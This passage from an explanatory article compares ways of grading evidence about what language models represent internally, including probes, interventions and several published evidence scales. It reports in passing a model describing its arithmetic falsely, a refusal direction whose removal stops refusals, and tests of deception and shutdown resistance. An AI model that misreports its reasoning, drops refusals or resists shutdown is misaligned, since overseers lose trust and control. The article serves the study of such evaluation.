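# Grading evidence about what AI models represent internally, from behavioural tests to mechanistic interpretability

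## What it means to say that a model represents something

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (its weights), which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by saying that the model represents something, such as the position on a game board or an intention to deceive. This is a claim about what happens inside the network, and researchers gather very different kinds of evidence for it. Some ask the model questions and score the answers. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the network's internal numbers, or change those numbers while the model runs and observe the output. The most ambitious try to work out the whole computation step by step, which is known as mechanistic interpretability. How well any of this evidence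 supports the claim depends on what the claim means, and "representation" has several meanings.

### One sentence on its way through a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The usual way of describing what happens inside a transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

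The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. The stream at any point is therefore just a sum:

stream after layer *n* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

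The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. For example, they can move information about "Dallas" to the final "is", where the model predicts the next token. MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" scores highest.

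An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and position for a given input. In a large model the list can have tens of thousands of entries, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In the residual stream, the activations that layers read from and write to, individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of entries along which activations shift when some property of the input changes. For example, the activation would move a long way along a Texas direction when the text concerns Texas. Different layers can use different sets of directions, so one stream can carry many pieces of information at once, and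 each piece stays until a later layer removes it.

*mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, describes a stable way to widen the residual stream, and DeepSeek's newer V4 models run four parallel streams with learned mixing between them. An activation is still a list of numbers at a layer and position, but researchers also have to specify the stream when they describe its location.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a substitute network that imitates the original with more readable parts, called features, and found that features for Texas were active partway through. When they suppressed those features in the original model and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that bypassed the Texas step, so that step explains only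 part of how it reached "Austin". It is still natural to say that the model represented Texas, and the question is what that adds to the experimental result.

### Information, usability and use

In machine learning, saying that a model represents something may add very little. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that the field often uses "representation" as a synonym for an intermediate activation, so that any internal state counts. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a word used this liberally no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. In this loose sense, a network trivially represents its input, and no experiment could show otherwise.

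Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "represent" used in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it is statistically related to. Your heart rate represents your excitement in this sense. At the second level, the information must be something the system could use, because it bears on the system's goals or comes in a format that a later stage could plausibly read. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view in a form too entangled for a simple readout to recover, whereas later visual areas make it easy to read. Researchers often test for a usable format by checking whether a linear classifier can recover the property. At the third level, the state must actually affect what the system does. When someone judges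 the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many of their neurons carry information about that direction, but only those that contribute to the judgement represent it in this sense.

The Dallas sentence illustrates all three. If activations at the final word vary with the state the sentence is about, they carry information about the state. If a linear probe can predict the state from those activations, the information is usable. The California swap is evidence that the model uses the information.

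Baker and colleagues say the later levels are "not necessarily more correct" than the earlier ones, and that each suits different questions. For example, a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored something that will matter once they learn the language, but the third level does not count it because it does not yet change their behaviour. A state's causal role also does not settle what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its strike at prey, but they still dispute whether activity there represents food or small moving objects.

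Which level an evaluator needs depends on the task. Someone building a monitor that reads a property off the activations may need only the second level, much as a brain-computer interface can work with any signal it can decode. Explaining why the model acted as it did requires the third. A claim can mislead when its evidence supports one sense of "represents" and readers take it in the other. This may be common. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none did the reverse. Baker and colleagues advise computer scientists to say which sense they mean.

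### Harding's three criteria

Harding gives the demanding sense a precise form. A system performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For every input *s*, the part of the network before some chosen point produces an activation *h(s)*, and the part after it turns *h(s)* into an output. The activations for all the inputs together form a pattern. That pattern represents a property *Z*, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

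- **Information:** the pattern bears information about *Z*.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get *Z* wrong for some input.

Information has its standard mathematical meaning, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the property *Z* from seeing the activation *h*: I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), where H measures uncertainty. It describes the whole pattern of activations, because a single activation with nothing to compare it to can't rule out any value of the property.

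In her invented example, BERT, an early transformer language model, has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The first two criteria cannot express that suggestion. They describe activations that vary with part of speech and a model that relies on them, which helps to explain the model's successes. But if a state stands for whatever it correlates with, then the state that "waltzes" produces stands for "verb, or noun that looks like a verb", and it is correct. Baker and colleagues make the same point about people who see a face in an electrical outlet. On the information-only view, these people's brains have accurately registered a face-or-outlet. To call such a state an error, one has to say what it is supposed to track.

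Misrepresenting something also differs from not representing it at all. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, the model might reject the same sentence, but for a different reason. An intervention can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model represents a noun as a verb, correcting only that information should improve its output.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has misrepresented something or misused an accurate representation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Features that are normally active when the model can answer a question were weakly active, and they inhibited other features that lead it to admit ignorance. When the researchers suppressed the first group strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This looks like misrepresentation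 if the first group means "answer known", because the model did not know the answer. But those features may mean only "familiar name", which would be accurate because Karpathy is well known. The error would then lie in how later layers use them. The experiment does not show which reading is correct.

Yetman would drop the third criterion, that it must be possible for the state to be wrong, because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A traveller who reads an accurate map of Toronto back to front will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can use a map that gets only the highways right. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

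Both cases are sound, but they weaken the criterion less than they seem to. It requires only that error be possible, and each of those maps can be wrong about Toronto. The cases do show that nobody should attribute a mistake to a state before knowing how the rest of the system uses it, which is also the difficulty in the Karpathy case. Yetman's other objection is stronger. Harding ties representation to one task, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain any journey across the city. However, an evaluator can test only some range of inputs and should specify that range.

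Harding offers the criteria as building blocks of a theory and says they can be met to different degrees. They give the most useful definition for anyone who has to explain or predict a model's errors. Under this definition, an activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the model can get the property wrong. If a probe can recover a property but nobody has shown that the model uses it, "decodable" is a safer word than "represented".

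### Why a correct answer leaves the process open

Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. It might have added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do, or it might have memorised the sum. Lindsey and colleagues found something else. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. The answer fits all three processes, and the model's own account pointed to the wrong one. (The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the case establishes that such a mismatch occurs and says little about how often.)

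Yetman treats the look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their answers, as the main rival to explanations in terms of representations. Testing a model on new inputs can rule out a plain table, because a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but it does not identify which of the remaining possible processes the model uses. *Representation in Large Language Models* (Yetman, 2024), an earlier abstract, adds that neither performance nor underlying competence determines the other.

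In a very simple network one can prove that the gap exists. Let a network multiply its input *x* by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden activation, and multiply that by W₂ to get its output. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁*x* = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)*x*

The two sides give the same output for every input, while the hidden activation changes from W₁*x* to AW₁*x*. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) follows such a network as its weights move between equivalent settings. The output stays fixed while the hidden activations drift, which affects both linear decoding and sensitivity to noise.

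Trained networks can also behave alike while differing internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came to have closely matching accuracy, but their internal activations remained measurably different. The paired networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, so their behaviour did not match exactly.

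In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random seed. The models completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to", and all ten were 91 to 99% accurate. To find which attention heads carried the answer, the researchers copied head outputs recorded on one prompt into the model as it processed another, and looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two of the runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five heads. The runs may still represent the same things, but they differ in where they carry the answer, so a claim about a particular head can be true of one run and false of another.

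The same researchers also built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No one can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs at that delay, however many trials they run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. With access to a model's weights and activations, an evaluator can likewise examine the intermediate states on which rival explanations differ, and can alter one and observe the effect. Even with this access, the inquiry remains incomplete, because a language model accepts far too many prompts for anyone to try them all.

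### Writing a claim that a test can refute

"The model knows where Dallas is" gives a tester nothing to fail. Baker and colleagues offer a template for a hypothesis about usable information: "[relevant information] is represented in [layer or area] in [format]". A claim about use in a language model needs rather more. It should name the model, the property, the location, the range of inputs and the role that the representation is said to play. For the Dallas sentence, with a location and range chosen for illustration, it might read:

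> Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the state containing X when given prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing X is", where X is one of 200 cities across the United States. The representation is in the residual stream at the last word, in the middle third of the layers, and later layers use it to select the capital.

Several results would count against this claim. Activations at that location might not distinguish the states. Swapping one state's pattern for another's might not change the answer, or might change it for Dallas and Oakland but few other cities. The effect already varied in the published experiment, where Lindsey and colleagues had to apply the swap more strongly when the replacement was not a US state. The claim also predicts particular mistakes. If the model wrongly places Spokane in Oregon, it should answer "Salem", and the activation should show Oregon. A wrong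 answer with the right state in the activation would suggest that the error came from a later step.

A claim should also state its pass mark before the test is run. In audits of seven larger language models, He and colleagues registered each claim in advance, along with its threshold, the candidate sets of heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims. The usual practice is to estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and judge the claim by that estimate. With 100 prompts, this practice endorsed claims that missed the threshold by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

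Small changes in the wording of a claim can also change what a test must do. To certify that some set of at most two heads carries the answer, a tester needs to find only one such set, and claims of this kind took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Certifying that no such set exists took 100,000 to 300,000, because the tester must rule out every single head and every pair. Similarly, showing that a model uses nothing but a given representation requires ruling out the alternatives, which isn't necessary to show that the model uses it.

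## Published scales for grading the evidence

A tester who has written down a claim and its pass mark still has to decide how strongly a result supports the claim. In 2026 several groups of researchers published scales for this purpose. Most of them sort evidence by the kind of test that produced it, and rank evidence from changing something inside the network above a correlation found there. The scales look similar, but they measure somewhat different things, so the same experiment can reach the top of one and the middle of another.

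### What medicine does

Medicine has graded evidence for decades. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research into deception and other human-like failures of AI models, cites two medical schemes as precedents.

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (OCEBM) published its current levels of evidence in 2011. When the question is whether a treatment helps, a systematic review of randomised trials is level 1 evidence. A single randomised trial is level 2, a controlled study without randomisation is level 3, and a series of cases is level 4. Level 5 is reasoning from mechanism, which means inferring from biology that a treatment should work. The ranking changes with the question. When the question is how common a disease is, the best evidence is a recent survey of a random sample of local people.

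The second scheme, GRADE, rates all the evidence about one outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the grade if the studies are prone to bias, have inconsistent results, are too small to give a precise answer or measured something only indirectly relevant, or if unwelcome results probably went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. Badly run trials can therefore end up with a lower grade than a careful observational study. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, since a doctor may sensibly recommend a cheap and harmless treatment on weak evidence.

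Raising and lowering grades in this way also works well for evidence about AI models. Changing a network's activations is an experiment, like a randomised trial, but a study that used 20 prompts and only one way of changing the activations should get a lower grade than its design alone would justify.

Mechanistic evidence ranks at the bottom of the OCEBM levels but at or near the top of every scale for AI models, because the two fields use "mechanism" differently. The medical level covers predictions about an outcome that nobody has checked, whereas interpretability researchers alter the mechanism and observe the outcome. The medical warning still applies to anyone who finds a mechanism on one set of prompts and infers from it how the model will behave on others.

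### Answers, probes and interventions

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, use three levels of evidence for claims about machine cognition. They illustrate them with a false-belief test from child psychology. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Where will he look for it?

At the behavioural level, the tester asks the model this question and scores the answer. This works with any model, even one whose weights are secret, and lets testers compare its scores with those of humans. But a model that answers "blue" may have tracked Maxi's belief, memorised the story from its training data, or relied on a superficial cue. Changing the story, for example by giving the cupboards transparent doors, narrows down the possible explanations, but the evidence is still indirect.

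At the representational level, the tester trains a probe on the model's activations to recover where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. Despite the level's name, a successful probe shows only that Maxi's belief can be decoded, which is weaker than showing that the model represents it in Harding's sense. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the puzzle itself, and that the model may not use information that a probe can recover.

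The mechanistic level addresses the second of these problems by testing whether changing the model's activations changes its answer. If the tester edits the activations to encode the green cupboard as the believed location, and the answer switches from blue to green, the encoded belief probably helps cause the answer. The name "mechanistic" is also too strong, because the experiment can show that the model uses the information without showing how the model computes it.

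van Duijn and colleagues consider the third level the strongest, and think a claim has high support when evidence from all three agrees. They also surveyed how much work exists at each level:

| Claimed capability | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models | growing | growing | growing |
| Theory of mind (tracking what others believe) | extensive | sparse | sparse |
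| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

These ratings describe the quantity of research, not its quality or results, and cover only language models tested on their own. For agents, which act through tools and respond to feedback, the survey lists no mechanistic evidence for any of the five capabilities. The only representational entry for agents compares their designs with a theory of consciousness, without using a probe. These gaps exist partly because interventions require access to a model's weights, so most outside researchers work with small models and narrow tasks. Developers can study their own largest models, but their results are hard for anyone else to replicate.

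### Pearl's ladder

van Duijn and colleagues rank the tests but give less attention to the exact conclusions that each one allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, address this with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning in general. Each rung is a type of question:

1. **Association:** does A correlate with B?
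2. **Intervention:** does changing A change B?
3. **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?

Their central rule is that evidence at one rung does not license claims at the next.

Joshi and colleagues work through the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let *h* be the activation at some layer, and let *y* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. On the first rung, a researcher finds that the activation predicts refusal:

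p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*)

This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might have encoded something else about the prompt, such as its topic, that affects both the activation and the refusal. The activation would then predict refusal even if changing it had no effect on whether the model refuses.

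To reach the second rung, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value *h̃*, lets the rest of the network run, and compares

p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with p(*y*)

Here "do" marks a value that the researcher imposed rather than one that arose from the prompt. If the two probabilities differ, then intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't prove that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

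On the third rung, researchers take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest ones. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with an altered activation, and compare the outputs. Counterfactuals about a concept are much harder to answer, such as whether the model would have refused if it had taken the request to be harmful. The researcher would have to know that the edit changed the model's estimate of harm without changing anything that doesn't depend on it, which requires a theory of how the network's internal variables depend on each other. Joshi and colleagues include among their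 open questions when activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, amounts to a true counterfactual.

To see how often wording overstates the evidence, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its language. About half the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported, often because verbs such as "encodes" have both causal and looser uses. The count depends on how the annotators mapped verbs to rungs, so it measures the potential for misunderstanding. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

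Evidence on the right rung may still fit several explanations, a problem called identifiability. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers report causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a single explanation. In a second audit, two human coders reviewed 30 papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

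### Levels that depend on the claim

Gupta and colleagues are concerned with a different leap. Researchers often begin with a vivid demonstration, such as a model that appears to lie, and soon write about what the model intended. The paper proposes three levels of evidence, which describe what a result allows a researcher to claim:

- **Behavioural evidence** supports a claim of the form "in setting *S*, according to evaluator *E*, behaviour *B* occurs at rate *p*". A benchmark can show in this way how often a model agrees with a user's false belief.
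- **Functional evidence** shows that the behaviour reliably has some safety-relevant effect in a realistic setting. To claim that a model misleads people, researchers would normally have to test it with people.
- **Causal-mechanistic evidence** shows why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations.

The middle level has no counterpart in the textbook or on Pearl's ladder. It concerns what happens in the world after the model produces its output, whereas van Duijn and colleagues' middle level concerns information inside the model. A developer's report of "level 2 evidence of deception" could therefore mean that users formed false beliefs or that a probe could separate true statements from false ones, and neither finding implies the other.

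The top level is also broader than its name suggests. The cause may be an internal mechanism, a training signal, a condition in the prompt, or the software around the model. For example, if a model stops resisting shutdown when researchers make the instruction to allow shutdown clearer, they have intervened and found a cause without examining the model's activations.

Gupta and colleagues describe the levels as "claim-relative, not hierarchical". A study can provide causal-mechanistic evidence for a narrow mechanism without first showing that the behaviour does any harm. OCEBM similarly ranks evidence differently for different questions. However, Gupta and colleagues consider claims about intent or mechanism unsupported without evidence at the third level, and say that researchers who lack it should make a weaker claim.

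Evidence at the same level can vary in quality. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same model responses with different judge models and scoring rules, the reported rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, although all of these figures are behavioural evidence. The paper covers quality in separate recommendations, for instance on sample size and scorer reliability, whereas GRADE would include these factors in the grade.

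### Verdicts that can be lowered

Mechanistic Validity, a website with a framework for judging claims that a component of a network carries out a particular computation, does build quality into the grade. The site's main pages carry no author's name, and the project's taxonomy page dates from May 2026. It has no institution or journal behind it that would lend it authority, but it is the most detailed of these schemes. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five tiers:

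1. **Proposed:** someone has defined the claim, derived a testable prediction and measured something. Probe results without an intervention belong here.
2. **Causally suggestive:** disrupting the component changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random set of components of the same size.
3. **Mechanistically supported:** the component can also produce the behaviour with little help from the rest of the model, and disrupting it affects that behaviour much more than others. The result holds across, for example, different prompt templates or random seeds.
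4. **Triangulated:** methods that rest on different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears with new kinds of prompts or in a model of another size.
5. **Validated (within scope):** researchers know what every part does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction. They have also tested where the mechanism stops working.

A claim can also be "underdetermined", if several explanations fit the evidence equally well, or "disconfirmed". The weakest part of the evidence sets the tier, so an unreliable measurement keeps a claim at "proposed" even if the rest of the evidence is good. This rule is stricter than GRADE, in which raters can weigh a strength against a weakness.

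One well-known finding shows why a grade may need to be lowered. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers identified a circuit that completes sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the book. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues (2024) showed that this figure drops below 50% when the replacements are activations from other inputs. A claim about the circuit's performance therefore has to specify the type of ablation.

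Only findings about toy models, such as a tiny transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), have reached the top tier. Grading involves judgement even with such explicit conditions. *Verdicts* puts two findings in the third tier, one about how a model compares years and one about attention heads that suppress copying, while Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts both in the second.

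Controls may matter more than the type of test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims about how models explain their own decisions, in a setting where a cue in the prompt changed the decision. The cue left internal traces that the researchers could locate and recover. Three progressively stronger forms of evidence seemed to show that the models were using this information: attributing the effect to components, transplanting whole components between runs, and recovering which cue had been present. Each form needed its own control, and in the three main models every apparent success failed that control. A later extension found one positive result in one model, but it compared interventions of unequal size, which weakens the result. A scale that graded these experiments by method alone would have placed some of them near the top.

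### The same experiment on four scales

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in the activations of several open models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal. This experiment would receive different grades on the four scales:

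| Scheme | Steps, in the order given | How the steps relate | Grade for the refusal experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Duijn and colleagues | behavioural, representational, mechanistic | later steps are stronger, and all three together are best | mechanistic (third of three) |
| Joshi and colleagues | association, intervention, counterfactual | evidence at one rung does not license claims at the next | intervention (second of three) |
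| Gupta and colleagues | behavioural, functional, causal-mechanistic | the claim determines which level it needs | causal-mechanistic (third of three) |
| Mechanistic Validity | proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, validated | each tier includes the conditions of the one before | at least causally suggestive (second of five) |

Gupta and colleagues name the experiment as a model example of third-level evidence. The other grades come from applying each scheme's definitions. No one disputes what happened when the direction was removed, but the schemes differ on what evidence, if any, ranks above such a result. Van Duijn and colleagues put a successful intervention at their highest level, while Joshi and colleagues reserve a further rung for counterfactuals, and Mechanistic Validity calls for agreement between independent methods and an account of every part.

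The schemes also disagree about necessity and sufficiency. Mechanistic Validity treats necessity as easier to show than sufficiency. If disrupting a component damages the behaviour, the component counts as necessary, and a claim can reach the second tier. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third rung and hold that an intervention shows sufficiency at most. They disagree partly because they define sufficiency differently. Joshi and colleagues call a component sufficient if changing it is enough to shift the output, whereas Mechanistic Validity requires that the component can produce the behaviour almost alone. But they also disagree about what the evidence shows, since an average effect over many prompts does not establish that the component was needed for any particular prompt. Another pathway may sometimes have been able to compensate.

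Grades for the same model can differ widely between scales. Van Duijn and colleagues count Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, as a case with evidence at all three levels. *Case Studies* rates it only "causally suggestive", partly because "world model" implies more than a board position that a linear probe can decode. An evaluator who reports a grade should therefore name the scale and describe the experiment in a sentence, because "Level 3" is nearly useless on its own.

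### Strong evidence for a modest claim

The Othello verdicts differ partly because one grades only the evidence and the other also considers how much is being claimed. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar distinction between weak and strong senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a model has a world model if a probe can decode the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the world model must also be coherent, play a causal role and support generalisation to new situations. They conclude that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense. The evidence for this weaker claim can be excellent.

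Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, rank claims about what a model understands rather than the evidence for them. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it also links such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it has found a compact rule behind the facts and no longer needs to memorise them one by one. The evidence for each kind could be anything from a test score to a fully traced circuit. For the same model, an evaluator might have interventions that support conceptual understanding but only test scores that suggest principled understanding.

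Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* states that the level of description belongs to the claim, not to the instrument. Activation patching may show that a certain layer matters for making verbs agree with their subjects. If a researcher then writes that the layer *computes* agreement, the claim is now about what operation is performed rather than where something happens, but the evidence is the same. The same page warns that inflating claims in this way makes failed replications look like contradictions, when they may have tested a different claim.

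A single number is a poor summary of the evidence because a claim can do well on one dimension and remain untested on another, and averaging the two hides this. A more informative summary lists what each test showed and which tests nobody has run, then states the strongest conclusion the results support.

### Five questions

None of these scales separately assesses whether a representation has been labelled correctly. Suppose that a direction in the activations predicts when a model is planning a cyberattack, and that removing the direction stops the planning. The evidence that this direction represents cyberattack planning would rate well on all of the scales. But the direction might represent long chains of technical reasoning in general, and be just as active while the model improves a compiler. The label would then be wrong even though every experimental result was correct. Mechanistic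 Validity covers part of this problem by assessing whether an effect is specific, and Joshi and colleagues discuss it under identifiability, but it should be graded separately.

The sections that follow take up five questions:

1. Does the model behave as if it had the representation?
2. Is the information present in its activations?
3. Does the model use that information?
4. Does the representation mean what its label says?
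5. By what mechanism does the model compute the representation and use it?

They combine the published schemes with Harding's criteria, and no standards body or research community has adopted them. The first three correspond to the textbook's levels. The fourth covers the possibility of error, since nobody can call a state mistaken without knowing what it stands for. The fifth separates showing that a component matters from explaining what it does, because the word "mechanistic" is often used for both. Gupta and colleagues' functional level is missing because it concerns the effects of behaviour, which become relevant when someone has to decide what to do about a model.

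The questions are ordered roughly by increasing effort, but a negative answer to one does not always settle the next. For example, van Duijn and colleagues mention models without instruction training that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format, but may still assign higher probability to the correct completion. An evaluator may also stop early. A monitor that only has to read a property off the activations requires an answer to the fourth question but not the fifth. Within each question, the evaluator can borrow GRADE's procedure by starting from the type of test, then lowering the grade for small samples, missing controls or results that depend on one method, and raising it for large effects that grow with the strength of the intervention.

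The evidence for the Dallas sentence answers some of these questions better than others. The California swap is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features, though the shortcut means that it did not depend entirely on the Texas step. It is less clear what the features mean. They might stand for the state that contains the city, or for anything associated with Texas, and the swap would probably have worked either way. Lindsey and colleagues traced part of the mechanism for this prompt, but that does not show how the model handles other cities.

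## Testing the claim by behaviour

Several internal processes can lead to the same correct answer, so a behavioural test gives evidence about what happens inside a model only if it includes inputs on which those processes would give different answers.

### Ways to pass without the representation

A model can pass a behavioural test without having the representation, so the tester starts by writing down how that could happen. The model may have memorised the questions, or it may rely on a surface cue, such as a word that usually accompanies the right answer. In tests of deception or self-preservation, it may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, or following one of two reasonable readings of an instruction. Gupta and colleagues recommend listing two to five alternative explanations before the experiment and reporting afterwards which of them remain plausible.

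Gupta and colleagues also audited DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios meant to test whether a model deceives. In one scenario, a wealthy client has obtained a charity's certificate for a $50,000 donation and wants the model to present it to the tax authority. According to the scoring notes, the client never made the donation, so a model that presents the certificate counts as deceptive. But the prompt leaves this fact out, so a model that believed the certificate was genuine would also present it. They found that 27 of the scenarios had at least one version that left out a fact like this. DeceptionBench's reported 97.1% agreement with human raters concerns how answers are scored, so it doesn't show that the scenarios themselves are sound.

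### A false-belief story with controls

The story about Maxi's chocolate shows how to use a list of rival explanations to design a test of whether a model keeps track of what Maxi believes. Each version opens by mentioning a blue cupboard, a green cupboard and a drawer. Someone moves the chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one, and the tester asks where Maxi will look for it.

| Story | Tracks Maxi's belief | Recalls the textbook answer (where he left it) | Names the first place mentioned | Takes the question to be where the chocolate is |
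|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi is away during the move | blue | blue | blue | green |
| Maxi watches the move | green | blue | blue | green |
| Maxi is away, and the story mentions the green cupboard first | blue | blue | green | green |
| Maxi is away, and his sister phones to tell him, wrongly, that the chocolate is in the drawer | drawer | blue | blue | green |

The original story cannot separate belief tracking from memory or from a cue about word order, but the version in which Maxi watches the move can. A more elaborate shortcut, which names the old place if Maxi was away and the new place if he was there, would give the right answer in the first three stories but the wrong one in the story with the phone call. With equal numbers of all four stories, the textbook answer is right half the time, the other two rivals in the table a quarter of the time, and the elaborate shortcut three quarters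 of the time.

One could keep inventing shortcuts, but they become more like actually tracking beliefs. A rule that picks the place where Maxi last saw or heard that the chocolate was is arguably already a simple way of tracking his belief.

The phone call makes the drawer the last place mentioned, so some stories should mention another place after it. The tester should also change the names, objects and colours, since a model may have memorised the word "blue". It also helps to ask where the chocolate is now and where Maxi first put it. If a model gets these wrong, it has lost track of the events, and we can learn little about beliefs from its answer about Maxi. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring such side skills separately, including the ability to answer in the required format.

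### Different histories, same state

The Maxi controls work because the tester knows which events should leave Maxi with the same belief. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method for systems that have a finite number of states and fixed, fully known rules. The rules determine which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. For a driver following directions, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

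Researchers often test a model of a rule-based system by checking whether the next move it predicts is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show how weak this test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Any two different positions allow different sequences of future moves, but the difference may appear only many moves later.

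Both tests therefore use longer continuations. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

- **Compression:** the tester picks two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of cases in which it does.
- **Distinction:** the tester picks two histories that lead to different states, and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's own behaviour that correspond to real differences between the states.

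Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated three kinds of route between the start and end points of real rides: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million routes, and the transformers they analysed had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

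| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
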